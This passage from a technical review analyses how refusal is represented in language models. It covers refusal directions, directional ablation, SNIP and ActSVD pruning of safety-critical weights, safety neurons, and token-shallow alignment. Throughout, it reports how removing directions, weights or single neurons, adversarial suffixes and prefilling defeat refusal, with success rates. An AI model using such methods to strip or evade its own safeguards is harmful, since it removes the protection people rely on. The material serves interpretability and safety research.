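Yet adding almost any of the directions had much the same effect. Joad and colleagues used a test set on which the unmodified models refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. When they added any one of the 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B, it refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced. The direction from requests that treat the model as human made it point out that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

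These figures alone would be weak evidence, because the effects of different directions can't differ much when a model refuses nearly everything. Joad and colleagues also tried lower strengths and report broadly the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals. The one clear exception was in Qwen-7B-Chat, where the direction from incomplete requests, at the strength they chose, left refusal of harmful prompts at its starting rate of 50%.

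Removing directions gave very different results. In Gemma-2-9B, removing a direction computed from a single category reversed at most 14.1% of refusals across a mixed pool of harmful prompts, and most of these directions reversed under 5%. Removing a direction computed from prompts of all 11 categories together reversed 81.1%. The mixed direction also reversed more refusals than any single-category one in Llama-3-8B (69.5%, against at most 39.1%) and Qwen-7B-Chat (87.1%, against at most 73.5%).

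The geometry of the cones helps explain why adding a direction and removing it have such different effects. Suppose two category directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding a vector of length 10 along one moves the activations by 5 along the other, which may be enough to trigger a refusal. But ablating one leaves 75% (1 − 0.25) of a vector along the other. A large addition along any of these directions therefore also increases the component they share, while ablating one leaves most of each of the others. Mixing the categories averages out what is specific to each and gives a better estimate of the shared component.

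Some single-category figures are surprisingly low. The general safety direction reversed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma-2-9B, yet Joad and colleagues also report that ablating a safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety benchmarks. These results are hard to reconcile, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the large gap between single and mixed directions.

Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part directly with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They found a small set of features that were active across many kinds of refusal, and many more that were specific to one or a few kinds. Adding a direction built from ten refusal features increased refusal much more than adding random features did. Joad and colleagues therefore see the 11 directions as different mixtures of partly shared features.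 This rules out a single refusal vector common to all categories, but it fits well with a single direction being enough to control most of them.

### Whether the model computes refusal along it

A direction can control a behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion", in which changing activations along a direction alters behaviour through an otherwise dormant pathway. This is a particular concern for directions found by optimisation, because the search can return any vector with the right effect, whether or not the model normally uses it.

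Better evidence comes from cases where the activations change without direct interference. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string of text that makes a model comply with the harmful request it is attached to. On 128 harmful instructions, the last-token activations of Qwen 1.8B normally pointed strongly along the refusal direction. A random suffix of the same length made little difference, but the adversarial suffix reduced this alignment to about the level of harmless instructions. It also shifted the attention of the eight heads that contributed most to the direction from the instruction to the suffix.

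So in this model the direction tracked refusal under ordinary processing. But the test covered one suffix and one small model, and the suffix may have changed other things that mattered as much. Wollschläger and colleagues ran a similar check on one of their independent directions by searching for suffixes that would suppress it and elicit compliance. The suffixes greatly weakened the direction and worked 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it. Prompts can therefore weaken at least one other direction. But because the search also rewarded compliance, it doesn't show that weakening the direction caused the model to comply.

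When Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the refusal direction from the output of one layer in OLMo-3, the model refused more of the 100 harmful requests tested, which is difficult to reconcile with the direction being a simple on–off switch. The subtraction changed the model's decision on half of the requests, 33 from compliance to refusal and 17 from refusal to compliance. Subtracting five random directions changed none, so the refusal direction clearly mattered. Yet removing it through the weights had eliminated refusal in the same model.

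One possible explanation is that ablation sets the component along r to zero, which may not be the value associated with compliance. If the component is usually negative for requests the model would answer, raising it to zero pushes the model towards refusing them.

Removing the refusal direction can also affect more than refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on a set of moral judgements fell from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions left accuracy near 75%. Llama-3.1-8B therefore seems to use some of the same information for refusal and for judging right and wrong. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction did not reduce accuracy on the same questions.

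Many components can contribute to a refusal decision that appears as a single direction. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson measured how much each attention head contributed specifically to the refusal decision at the last template token. The largest contributor accounted for 11.7% of the heads' total, the top ten for 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. The feed-forward layers supplied a further 38% of what was written to the activations at that token. Because dozens of components add to the refusal direction, its narrowness does not imply that only a few weights produce it.

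## Sparse and low-rank regions of the weights

Dozens of components can write along the refusal direction even if each relies on only a small part of its weights to do so. Wei and colleagues looked for such parts in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat by deleting pieces of the weight matrices and measuring which abilities the models lost. Most of their effort went into choosing which pieces to delete.

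### Scoring each weight entry

Wei and colleagues prepared two sets of prompts with responses. The safety set paired harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark with refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat generated. The utility set paired ordinary instructions with ordinary answers and left out anything related to safety. They drew 128 pairs from each set.

For a pair x, the loss L(x) is −log p(response | prompt), which is small when the model gives the response a high probability. A weight entry matters for refusal if setting it to zero would change the loss on refusals. Trying this for billions of entries, one at a time, would take far too long. Wei and colleagues instead estimated the change with SNIP, a score from research on shrinking networks:

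I(Wᵢⱼ) = average over x of |Wᵢⱼ · ∂L(x)/∂Wᵢⱼ|.

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes with the entry, and Wᵢⱼ is the entry's distance from zero, so their product approximates how much the loss would change if the entry were set to zero. An entry of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.02 scores 0.01, while an entry of 5 with a derivative of zero scores 0. Taking the absolute value before averaging stops opposite effects on different prompts from cancelling out.

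Wei and colleagues gave each entry one score on the safety set and another on the utility set. In every row of every matrix, they took the top-scoring entries for safety and dropped any that also ranked among the top for utility. The remaining entries made up the safety-critical region. In one of their most effective configurations, this removed about half of the top safety entries.

Without the subtraction, the method also damages the model's general abilities. Deleting the top safety entries ended refusal in the 7B model, but it cut average accuracy on six general tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. A model that can no longer form sentences can't refuse, so its failure to refuse isn't evidence of a separate safety region.

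Wei and colleagues also tried to locate refusal by finding where the model holds information about harm. They trained a simple classifier on each attention head's output to tell harmful from harmless instructions. The classifiers for about half of the 1,024 heads in the 7B model were more than 95% accurate, and even the worst was 78% accurate. But for the same loss in the model's accuracy, deleting the heads with the best classifiers disabled refusal less effectively than deleting the isolated entries. Information about harm is available almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a head is weak evidence that refusal depends on that head.

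SNIP approximates the effect of small changes, but deleting 3% of the entries in the 7B model sets roughly 200 million numbers to zero at once. It also scores each entry as if all the others stayed in place. If two entries back each other up, removing either one alone has little effect, so both can get low scores. SNIP is therefore better at finding weights that refusal currently depends on than at finding backups.

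The scores depended little on the later words of a refusal. When Wei and colleagues scored weight entries using only the part of each response that announces the refusal, they isolated regions about as effective as those found using full refusals. This is what we would expect if alignment is token-shallow.

### Removing directions of output

Wei and colleagues' second method, ActSVD, divides a weight matrix W by the directions of its output instead of by its entries. Let X contain the inputs that a layer receives while the model processes the refusals, with one column per token, so that the layer's outputs are WX. A singular value decomposition of WX finds perpendicular directions in these outputs and orders them by strength. Let U be the matrix whose columns are the r strongest directions. The projection Π = UUᵀ keeps the part of each output that lies along these directions and discards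 the rest. Among all matrices of rank r or less, ΠW reproduces the layer's outputs on the refusals with the smallest squared error.

The reason for decomposing WX, and not W alone, is that a matrix can act strongly along directions that refusals never use.

Running the procedure on the safety set gives one projection, Πₛ, and running it on the utility set gives another, Πᵤ. Here too, Wei and colleagues found that they had to separate the two. Removing just the strongest safety direction from each matrix reduced the 7B model's accuracy to 0.38. They therefore removed only

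ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W,

which leaves W − ΔW as the new matrix. Reading from the right, W produces an output, Πₛ keeps the part along the safety directions, and I − Πᵤ takes out of that part anything along the utility directions. (This is algebraically close to directional ablation.)

Suppose that outputs have two entries, the utility direction is (1, 0) and the safety direction is (0.6, 0.8). An output of (6, 8) lies entirely along the safety direction. The edit removes (0, 8) and leaves (6, 0), the part that general ability might need.

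The edit doesn't change the part of an output that lies along a utility direction, but it can still disturb ordinary outputs. In the same example, (5, 0) becomes (5, −2.4), because an output along the utility direction also lies partly along the safety direction. This side effect disappears when the two directions are perpendicular. Wei and colleagues found that safety and utility overlapped less in the MLP layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat than in its attention layers, whether they compared entries or directions.

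### How much they had to remove

Wei and colleagues tested the edited models on 100 AdvBench instructions not used for scoring. They gave the models each instruction plainly, with an adversarial suffix, and with altered sampling. For altered sampling, they made five attempts and counted the instruction as a success if at least one worked. The table shows the share of instructions that got past refusal and the accuracy on the six general tasks. Ranges cover the configurations that Wei and colleagues list as best.

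| Model and part removed | Plain request | Adversarial suffix | Any of five samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, under 1% of entries | 6–21% | 94–97% | 84–89% | 0.54–0.58 |
| 7B, 2–3% of entries | 70–92% | 97–99% | 91–95% | 0.51–0.53 |
| 7B, up to 96 of 4,096 ranks | 65–71% | 97–100% | 88–94% | 0.57–0.59 |
| 13B, under 1% of entries | 13–30% | 82–92% | 83–91% | 0.60 |
| 13B, 2.15% of entries | 98% | 97% | 95% | 0.53 |
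| 13B, up to 120 of 5,120 ranks (four configurations) | 30–41% | 97–99% | 88–91% | 0.60–0.62 |
| 13B, up to 120 of 5,120 ranks (a fifth) | 91% | 100% | 95% | 0.52 |

The usual summary, that 3% of entries or 2.5% of ranks are enough, is more accurate for entries than for ranks. Deleting 2% to 3% of entries made both models answer most plain requests. Removing ranks worked about as well on the 7B model, where changes of rank 6 had as much effect as changes of rank 96, so 2.5% is if anything too high for that model. But when ranks were removed from the 13B model, it still refused most plain requests in four of the five configurations, and in the fifth its accuracy fell to 0.52.

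The gap between plain requests and attacks is also hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues included Llama-2's system prompt only with the plain requests. That prompt made a large difference to directional ablation in the same family of models, so it may account for much of the gap.

Other deletions show that the choice of entries mattered. When Wei and colleagues deleted entries of the 7B model at random, accuracy fell below 0.5 once 10% were gone, and refusal also weakened. When they deleted the entries with the lowest safety scores, the model still refused nearly all plain requests with as many as 55% of its entries gone, so this did far less damage to refusal than deleting the safety-critical 3%.

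### What "utility preserved" means

Wei and colleagues treated an average accuracy above 0.5 as reasonable utility. This threshold is less demanding than it looks, because guessing would score about 0.375 on average. All six tasks are multiple choice, three with two possible answers and three normally with four. The models that had lost their top safety entries or strongest safety direction scored 0.35 and 0.38, so they did no better than guessing.

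The intact 7B model's score of 0.58 is about 0.2 above that floor. After Wei and colleagues deleted 2% to 3% of its weight entries, it scored 0.51 to 0.53, losing between a quarter and a third of that advantage. This is a substantial loss, though refusal declined much more. The rank edits to the same model barely lowered its score, so they are better evidence that refusal is separable from general ability, even though they disabled refusal less completely.

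Neither the multiple-choice tasks nor Wei and colleagues' count of refusal phrases tests whether a model can write a coherent paragraph. A model could write only nonsense and still stay above the accuracy threshold and count as having complied. The results show that the usual refusals disappeared, but not how many of the responses would have helped someone do harm.

The safety data are narrow too. The 420 instructions for scoring and the 100 for testing all came from AdvBench, so the experiment doesn't show whether the region is for refusal in general or only for refusing requests like AdvBench's.

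### Entries, neurons and heads

Percentages from different studies of this subject are often not comparable. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that about 5% of neurons account for most of the effect of safety training. This figure isn't comparable to Wei and colleagues' 3%, because Chen and colleagues counted MLP neurons and tested something different.

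They trained three base models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B) to follow instructions, then gave each one safety training with direct preference optimisation. They measured how much each MLP neuron's activation on the same text changed after safety training, and ranked the neurons by the size of that change.

Next, at each step of a response, they ran the safety-trained model, copied the activations of its top-ranked neurons into the model without safety training, and let that model choose the next token. Copying the activations of 20,000 neurons (5.7% of the total in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma) restored over 90% of the safety gain on the main benchmark, as measured by a reward model that scores how harmful a response is. Copying those of the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The recovery was sometimes smaller on other benchmarks, such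 as about 81% for Llama-2 on HarmBench.

Chen and colleagues looked for neurons that are sufficient to restore safe behaviour, while Wei and colleagues looked for weight entries that are necessary for refusal. A set can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. For example, if a model had two complete and independent refusal mechanisms, transplanting either one would restore refusal, but deleting only one would leave refusal intact.

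The units also differ greatly. One MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries in each of three matrices, or 12,288 in total, so Chen and colleagues' 20,000 safety neurons involve about 250 million entries. Wei and colleagues' region has a similar number, about 200 million, but they chose entries row by row, which spreads the region thinly over the whole model. Removing it takes about 120 entries from an average row of 4,096 and some input weights from almost every MLP neuron. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, left about 94% of Llama-2's MLP neurons alone.

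Chen and colleagues used a training method that only scales MLP activations up or down, so safety training could not change the attention layers. This may have made their result tidier than it would be for a commercial model. They acknowledge that developers usually train all the weights and that the effect of this on safety neurons is unknown.

The safety neurons they identified also affect helpfulness. When they trained models for helpfulness instead, about 15,000 of the top neurons were the same. Copying the activations of those shared neurons from the helpful model into the safe one made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. Safety and helpfulness seem to need different activations from many of the same neurons. Deleting those neurons would damage both, which may be one reason Wei and colleagues found so much overlap between their top entries.

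Newer models show similar sparsity. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The method gives every unit a switch and trains all the switches together, with a penalty for each unit that stays on. This should handle combinations of units better than scoring them one at a time, as SNIP does. The resulting circuit contained 3.03% of the attention heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% and preserved 92.1% of general ability.

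Yu and colleagues use "neuron" for any single output of a weight matrix followed by an activation function, not only for units in the MLPs, so their 0.79% isn't directly comparable with either earlier figure.

| Study | Unit | Share | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Weight entries | Up to 3% | Set to zero in an aligned model |
| Wei and colleagues | Ranks of each matrix | Up to 2.5% | Remove from an aligned model |
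| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | 2.9–5.7% | Copy activations into a model without safety training |
| Yu and colleagues | Attention heads and neurons, broadly defined | 3.03% and 0.79% | Remove from an aligned model |

### Whether different data lead to the same region

If refusal has a definite place in the weights, researchers should find it in the same place regardless of exactly which harmful prompts they use. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a meaningful safety region must meet this condition and two more familiar ones: changing the region should change how safely the model behaves, and should leave the model's other abilities intact. Earlier studies had mostly tested the other two.

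Li and colleagues ran four methods for finding safety regions, each on ten datasets, its original one and nine samples from another collection of harmful requests. They counted Wei and colleagues' two scores, SNIP and Wanda, as variants of one method. Wanda multiplies the size of a matrix entry by the size of the inputs it acts on. Of the other three methods, SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of a matrix, NLSR selects entries in the small add-on matrices (LoRA weights) that carry the safety training, and SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive layers.

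For ten regions S₀ … S₉, they measured overlap as intersection over union:

IoU = |S₀ ∩ … ∩ S₉| / |S₀ ∪ … ∪ S₉|,

the number of units in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one. Identical regions score 1. They then subtracted a utility region from every safety region, much as Wei and colleagues had done, and measured again.

| Method | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after subtracting utility |
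|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

SafeLayer gave no overlap figure. Li and colleagues confirmed on all ten datasets that models begin to separate harmful from harmless requests in their middle layers. But they couldn't reproduce the step that identifies the exact layers, and different test prompts gave different boundaries.

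The overlap was lowest for the regions with utility removed, which matter most to the argument. Because these regions change so much with the data, they are hard to describe as a fixed part of the model.

However, ten-way IoU can be low even when any two regions share most of their entries. If ten regions of 100 entries each have 60 entries common to all ten, and the other 40 are unique to each region, the union has 460 entries and the IoU is only 60/460, or 0.13. If ten regions of equal size have an IoU of 0.20, the entries common to all ten could make up from about 22% to 71% of each region. Ten random selections of 3% of a model's entries, by contrast, would have practically nothing in common.

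Some of the overlap also comes from the size of the weights, so it is not evidence of a safety region. SNIP and Wanda both multiply their scores by the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so large weights are more likely to appear in every region. Large weights also tend to score highly for utility. Subtracting the utility region therefore removes many of the entries that all ten regions share, and some of the drop in overlap would occur with any safety data.

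Other comparisons suggest that the kind of harmful request matters. Li and colleagues used SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B and measured the overlap as they added datasets one at a time. The overlap fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added was another sample from the same collection as most of the others, but by 23.7% when it was the original dataset. They also built datasets that each covered one category of harm, such as drugs or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, categories with more similar meanings had more similar regions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, though some of these could be due to chance because there were only five categories. The correlations for SafeNeuron were much weaker, at 0.12 to 0.28.

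Joad and colleagues found that refusals of different kinds have different but related directions, so it is unsurprising that the regions depend partly on the category of harm. The regions for drugs and trafficking may differ because the model uses different weights to recognise the two kinds of harm, even if the same weights then produce the refusal.

### One region or many

Wei and colleagues' central claim is that deleting some small set of weights disables refusal. Low overlap between identified sets is compatible with this, because deleting any one of ten different sets could have that effect, but it contradicts the stronger idea that each model has one safety region that any sensible method will find. Li and colleagues present their results as a test of consistency, not as a denial that the methods work in particular settings.

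They did not delete the regions they found, so their study doesn't show whether deleting a region identified from drug requests would also disable refusal of trafficking requests. Testing this would be more informative than any measure of overlap. If deleting any one region disabled refusal across all categories, the differences between regions would hardly matter in practice. If it disabled refusal only in that region's own category, "safety-critical region" would be a misleading name for what SNIP finds.

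Chen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. The neurons they found with one dataset improved safety on four other benchmarks, and the neuron rankings overlapped by more than 95% when they repeated the training with different random seeds. But the seeds changed only the training run, not the data, so this stability doesn't address Li and colleagues' objection. The transfer between benchmarks is more relevant, although it comes from a restoration test.

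The regions may share a core and differ mainly in entries near the cut-off, which would explain much of the disagreement. Scores vary continuously, so these entries will move in and out of a region as the data change. Li and colleagues mention this possibility. An easy test would be to delete only the entries that all ten regions share. If refusal disappeared, the core would be the important part and the headline figure of 3% would be too high.

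The alternative is that a model has many small sets of weights, each of which matters for refusal. If refusal needs every set, breaking any one of them stops it, and having more sets gives an attacker more targets. If the sets act as backups for each other, deleting one should do little. Overlap figures alone can't distinguish extreme fragility from redundancy.

There is evidence both that changing a single neuron can defeat refusal and that refusal has backups. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that in seven models, changing the activation of one MLP neuron was enough to defeat most refusals, and that more than one neuron in a model could have this effect. Backups fit a third explanation from Li and colleagues, that other neurons take over when someone disables or freezes a region. They also fit Wei and colleagues' finding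 that freezing safety-critical weights did not stop fine-tuning from removing refusal.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched directly for backup neurons in ten models that process both images and text. They identified neurons that contributed to refusing harmful text, then held those neurons at their average value for safe requests, so that they no longer responded to harmful text, and searched again. Three rounds found between 48 and 130 neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and the first round found only 38% to 78% of these. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons, with no neuron appearing twice.

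Disabling all the neurons from the three rounds reduced refusal of held-out requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. On a different dataset the reduction was only 2 to 21 points, so the choice of neurons, like that of the regions above, depends partly on the data used to find them. In some models, disabling the neurons mostly removed standard refusal phrases, and the model kept refusing in different wording. A phrase count like Wei and colleagues' would have exaggerated the effect in those models.

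The effect of disabling the neurons varied widely across models. On a separate set of directly harmful requests, refusal fell from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B may have more backup neurons than three rounds of searching could find, or its refusal may depend on combinations of neurons that a search for individual ones would miss.

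## What links the three findings by mathematics and by measurement

The findings about the direction and the weights overlap by definition, because removing a direction from the activations is equivalent to a particular edit of the weights. The finding about first tokens has no such mathematical connection to the other two. But the experiments behind the three findings share some ways of measuring refusal, which could make the results agree more than they otherwise would.

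### From a direction to an edit of the weights

Let r be the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and let P = I − rrᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by P removes its component along r, so P performs directional ablation. Each attention or MLP block computes some vector t from the residual stream x and adds Wt back to it, where W is the block's output matrix. Ablating r from the sum gives

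P(x + Wt) = Px + PWt.

If earlier ablations have removed r from x, then Px = x, and the only change is from Wt to PWt. Replacing W with PW therefore produces the same activations as ablating r. Arditi and colleagues prove that this holds for the whole model if the edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream, so they could treat their HarmBench results, which came from edited weights, as results about the direction.

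The edit changes each matrix W by −rrᵀW. This change has rank one because its output always lies along r. Adding a positive multiple of rrᵀW instead would amplify each matrix's output along r, and *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) uses a rank-one edit this way to strengthen refusal.

The rank removal of Wei and colleagues replaces W with

W − (I − Πᵤ)ΠₛW,

where Πₛ and Πᵤ are the projections onto the safety and utility directions. Suppose that refusals depend on only one output direction, r, so that Πₛ = rrᵀ. Suppose also that r is perpendicular to every direction that general ability needs, so that Πᵤr = 0. Then (I − Πᵤ)rrᵀW = rrᵀW, and the new matrix is W − rrᵀW, or PW. Under those two conditions, the edits are identical.

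If general ability uses r to some extent, Wei and colleagues' edit removes less of the component along r than directional ablation, which removes all of it regardless of what else the model uses it for. The share that survives Wei and colleagues' edit is the squared length of Πᵤr. In the earlier example with utility direction (1, 0) and safety direction (0.6, 0.8), that length is 0.6, so 36% survives.

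### Where the real edits differ

The two methods also derive their directions differently. Let μ be the average output on refusals and ν the average output on ordinary text, and suppose individual outputs hardly vary around these averages. The strongest safety and utility directions are then those of μ and ν, respectively. Wei and colleagues' edit changes outputs along the part of μ that is perpendicular to ν, while a difference in means gives μ − ν.

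If μ = (3, 4) and ν = (3, 0), both methods give (0, 4). If ν is (1, 0) instead, the first method still gives (0, 4), but the second gives (2, 4), which is about 27 degrees from (0, 4). So the methods can give different results even in a simple case with one direction for refusals and one for everything else.

A bigger difference is that Arditi and colleagues use one vector for the whole model, while Wei and colleagues compute separate subspaces for each of seven matrices in every layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so there are 224 of these matrices. Even the smallest edits Wei and colleagues list remove up to six ranks per matrix, or up to 1,344 directions in total.

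Only two of the seven matrices write to the residual stream. The other five produce the inputs to MLP neurons or the vectors that attention heads use to select and copy information. Their outputs are in different spaces, where r has no direct counterpart, so the equivalence can hold for at most two of the seven. Removing ranks might work by blocking r or by stopping attention heads from picking up the harmful words in a request. Measuring how much of the component along r remains on harmful requests after the edit would help distinguish these explanations.

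### Low rank and sparse are different properties

A small example shows what removing a direction does to individual weights. Take r = (0.6, 0.8) and a matrix W that doubles the first entry of a vector and leaves the second alone. Writing each row in its own brackets:

W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]

PW = [[1.28, −0.48], [−0.96, 0.36]]

For the input (1, 1), W gives (2, 1), whose component along r is 2. PW gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.

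The edit changes W by [[−0.72, −0.48], [−0.96, −0.64]]. The first column is 1.5 times the second, so the change has rank one, yet it alters all four entries, including the two that were zero. In a larger matrix, the entry in row i and column j changes by −rᵢ(rᵀW)ⱼ. The entry stays the same only if rᵢ or (rᵀW)ⱼ is zero, and a difference between two averages almost never contains an exact zero. Removing one direction from a large matrix therefore normally changes almost every entry, most of them slightly.

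A sparse matrix can also have high rank. In a diagonal matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, at most about 0.02% of the entries are nonzero, but the matrix has full rank if none of its diagonal entries is zero. Deleting a small, scattered set of entries from a weight matrix can likewise be a high-rank change. Wei and colleagues' figures of 3% of entries and 2.5% of ranks therefore measure two different kinds of concentration, and neither implies the other.

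A change can also be both sparse and low-rank, as when it alters a single entry. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (2009) studies when it is possible to recover a sparse matrix and a low-rank matrix from their sum, and gives this overlap as one reason recovery is sometimes impossible.

Ordinary training can produce changes that are sparse but not low-rank. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, meaning they differed by no more than 0.00001. But in the four models whose ranks are reported, the changes averaged over 99% of the maximum possible rank. For example, preference training left 81.4% of the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model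 unchanged, and the average rank of its changes was 99.8% of the maximum. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

These models learned mathematics and general preferences as well as safety, so the changed weights are not a safety-critical region. Mukherjee and colleagues report the rank of the changes but not their stable rank, so the changes could still act mainly along a few directions.

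### How single entries could serve one direction

Although sparsity and low rank are different, a single refusal direction could explain why some entries matter much more than others. Suppose that the loss L on a refusal depends on the output Wt only through its component along r, which is

s = Σ rᵢWᵢⱼtⱼ,

summed over all rows i and columns j. The derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵢⱼ is then L′(s)rᵢtⱼ. SNIP, the score that Wei and colleagues used to rank entries, multiplies this by Wᵢⱼ and takes the absolute value, which gives |L′(s)| · |rᵢWᵢⱼtⱼ|. In other words, it ranks each entry by the size of its contribution to the component along r.

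In the small example, with input (1, 1), the entry 2 contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the component along r, and the entry 1 contributes 0.8. Deleting the entry 2 would remove 60% of that component. In a real matrix, if a few thousand entries contributed most of the component along r, deleting them would have nearly the same effect on refusals as ablating r.

The entries that Wei and colleagues found may therefore be the ones that write the refusal direction. However, the algebra doesn't show that a few contributions are much larger than the rest. In a different model, the contributions could be spread evenly over millions of entries. The assumption that the loss depends only on r is also strong, since a refusal takes grammar and knowledge as well as a decision to refuse.

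### Why token depth does not follow

A model can have a single refusal direction without being token-shallow, and vice versa, as two invented models show.

The first model can refuse at any point, but only through one direction, r. At every position it checks the request and the response so far for harm. If it finds any and isn't already refusing, it writes r to the residual stream, which makes it break off and refuse with probability 0.99. It would still stop after forty prefilled tokens of burglary instructions. If the base model would break off with probability 0.01, and alignment changes nothing else, the KL divergence between the two models is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5, at every position in a harmful answer. This model is deeply aligned by the KL measure, but ablating r would end all its refusals.

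The second model refuses only at the first token, but through a hundred directions. It recognises a hundred kinds of harm, each with its own opening word for a refusal and its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Just before the response, the component f along direction b_k is 1 for a request of kind k and 0 for any other request. The opening word for kind k scores 20f − 10 and "Sure" always scores 0, so a harmful request gets a refusal, whose opening word scores 10. After the first token, the model predicts exactly what its base model would.

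Prefilling "Sure" defeats this model on every kind of request, but ablating a single direction hardly affects it. Ablating a unit vector u reduces the component along b_k from 1 to 1 − (u · b_k)². The hundred values of (u · b_k)² sum to at most 1, so at most one can exceed one half. Ablation can therefore make "Sure" more likely than the refusal for at most one kind of harm. Ablating the average of the hundred directions would lower each component to just 0.99 and each refusal's score from 10 to 9.8.

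This example depends on the routes producing different opening words. If every refusal began with "I", all hundred routes would share a last step, and removing the direction that raises the score of "I" would block them all.

Neither example determines how many weight entries are involved. Recognising harm could take a few thousand entries or most of the model, whether the model refuses at the first token or throughout the response.

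Training can change how refusal is arranged inside real models too. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests with three methods and measured which components influenced refusal most. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a single attention head had the largest effect. After training on written reasoning about safety, one MLP layer did, and after preference training the effect was spread over several MLP layers. The refusal directions also differed between the three versions, but this may be partly because the preference training used a somewhat different dataset.

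Mathematics alone doesn't connect token-shallow alignment to a single refusal direction, so if the two often occur together, the reason must be something about how developers train models.

### How much the measurements could create agreement

The findings may also be linked because researchers measured similar things. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction by its effect on the first response token, and in nine of their 13 models the best candidate came from the last token before the response. They used the same first-token score to filter prompts, removing harmful instructions the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones it seemed likely to refuse.

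The token position where a direction is read affects what it represents. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a separate one for refusal in the template tokens after it. Some attacks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A direction read just before the response is therefore more likely to reflect what produces the opening words than the recognition of harm.

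Wei and colleagues had two versions of their safety data, one with complete refusals (176 tokens per sequence on average) and one with only the opening judgement (49 tokens). They say they used the short version when deleting the weights least relevant to safety, but they don't say which version produced the headline figures. The omission matters little for entries, where the two versions gave similar results, but they report no such comparison for ranks.

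SNIP scores depend on gradients, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that predictable tokens produce small gradients. If so, the opening of a refusal will dominate the scores even when the data include the whole refusal.

This suggests a sceptical explanation of the three findings. Researchers looked for a direction and for weights that change the opening of a response, and found both. In a token-shallow model, changing the opening is enough to change the rest. Intervening on the direction or the weights would then change the opening as a prefill does, and would work on full responses mostly because the alignment is token-shallow.

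This is certainly right in part, because for any one prompt, the gradient of the first-token score gives a direction that makes a refusal opening less likely. But that direction could be different for every prompt. The choice of measurements doesn't explain why one direction works on a hundred new requests, or why removing it does so little damage to general ability. It also doesn't explain the finding about first tokens, since KL curves and prefill tests don't use directions or weights.

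### Comparing a direction with its opening word

The sceptical explanation predicts that changing a direction will have the same effect as changing the first word by hand. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested this on a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a factual question it can't answer correctly. In Qwen3-1.7B, such refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff".

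Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and pushed its activations along a refusal direction just before the response. The share of responses that opened with typical refusal words rose from 10% to 97%, but only 30% of the responses were refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the opening word without changing the activations also produced refusals about a third of the time. The direction therefore seemed to affect only the first word, though 30 questions are too few to show that the two effects are equal.

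The gap between 97% and 30% also shows how misleading a first-token measure can be. When Kazei applied the strongest push to questions the model had originally answered correctly, every response opened like a refusal, but 53% still contained the right answer.

This is the best direct evidence for the sceptical explanation, but it may not apply to refusals of harmful requests. Kazei intervened at the end of the last layer, where activations are one step away from word scores, while Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers. "As of" can also lead naturally into a factual answer, whereas "I cannot" seldom leads into instructions for burglary. In Gemma 2 2B, a very strong push at an earlier layer turned 87% of wrong answers into refusals, although pushes that strong can distort a model in other ways.

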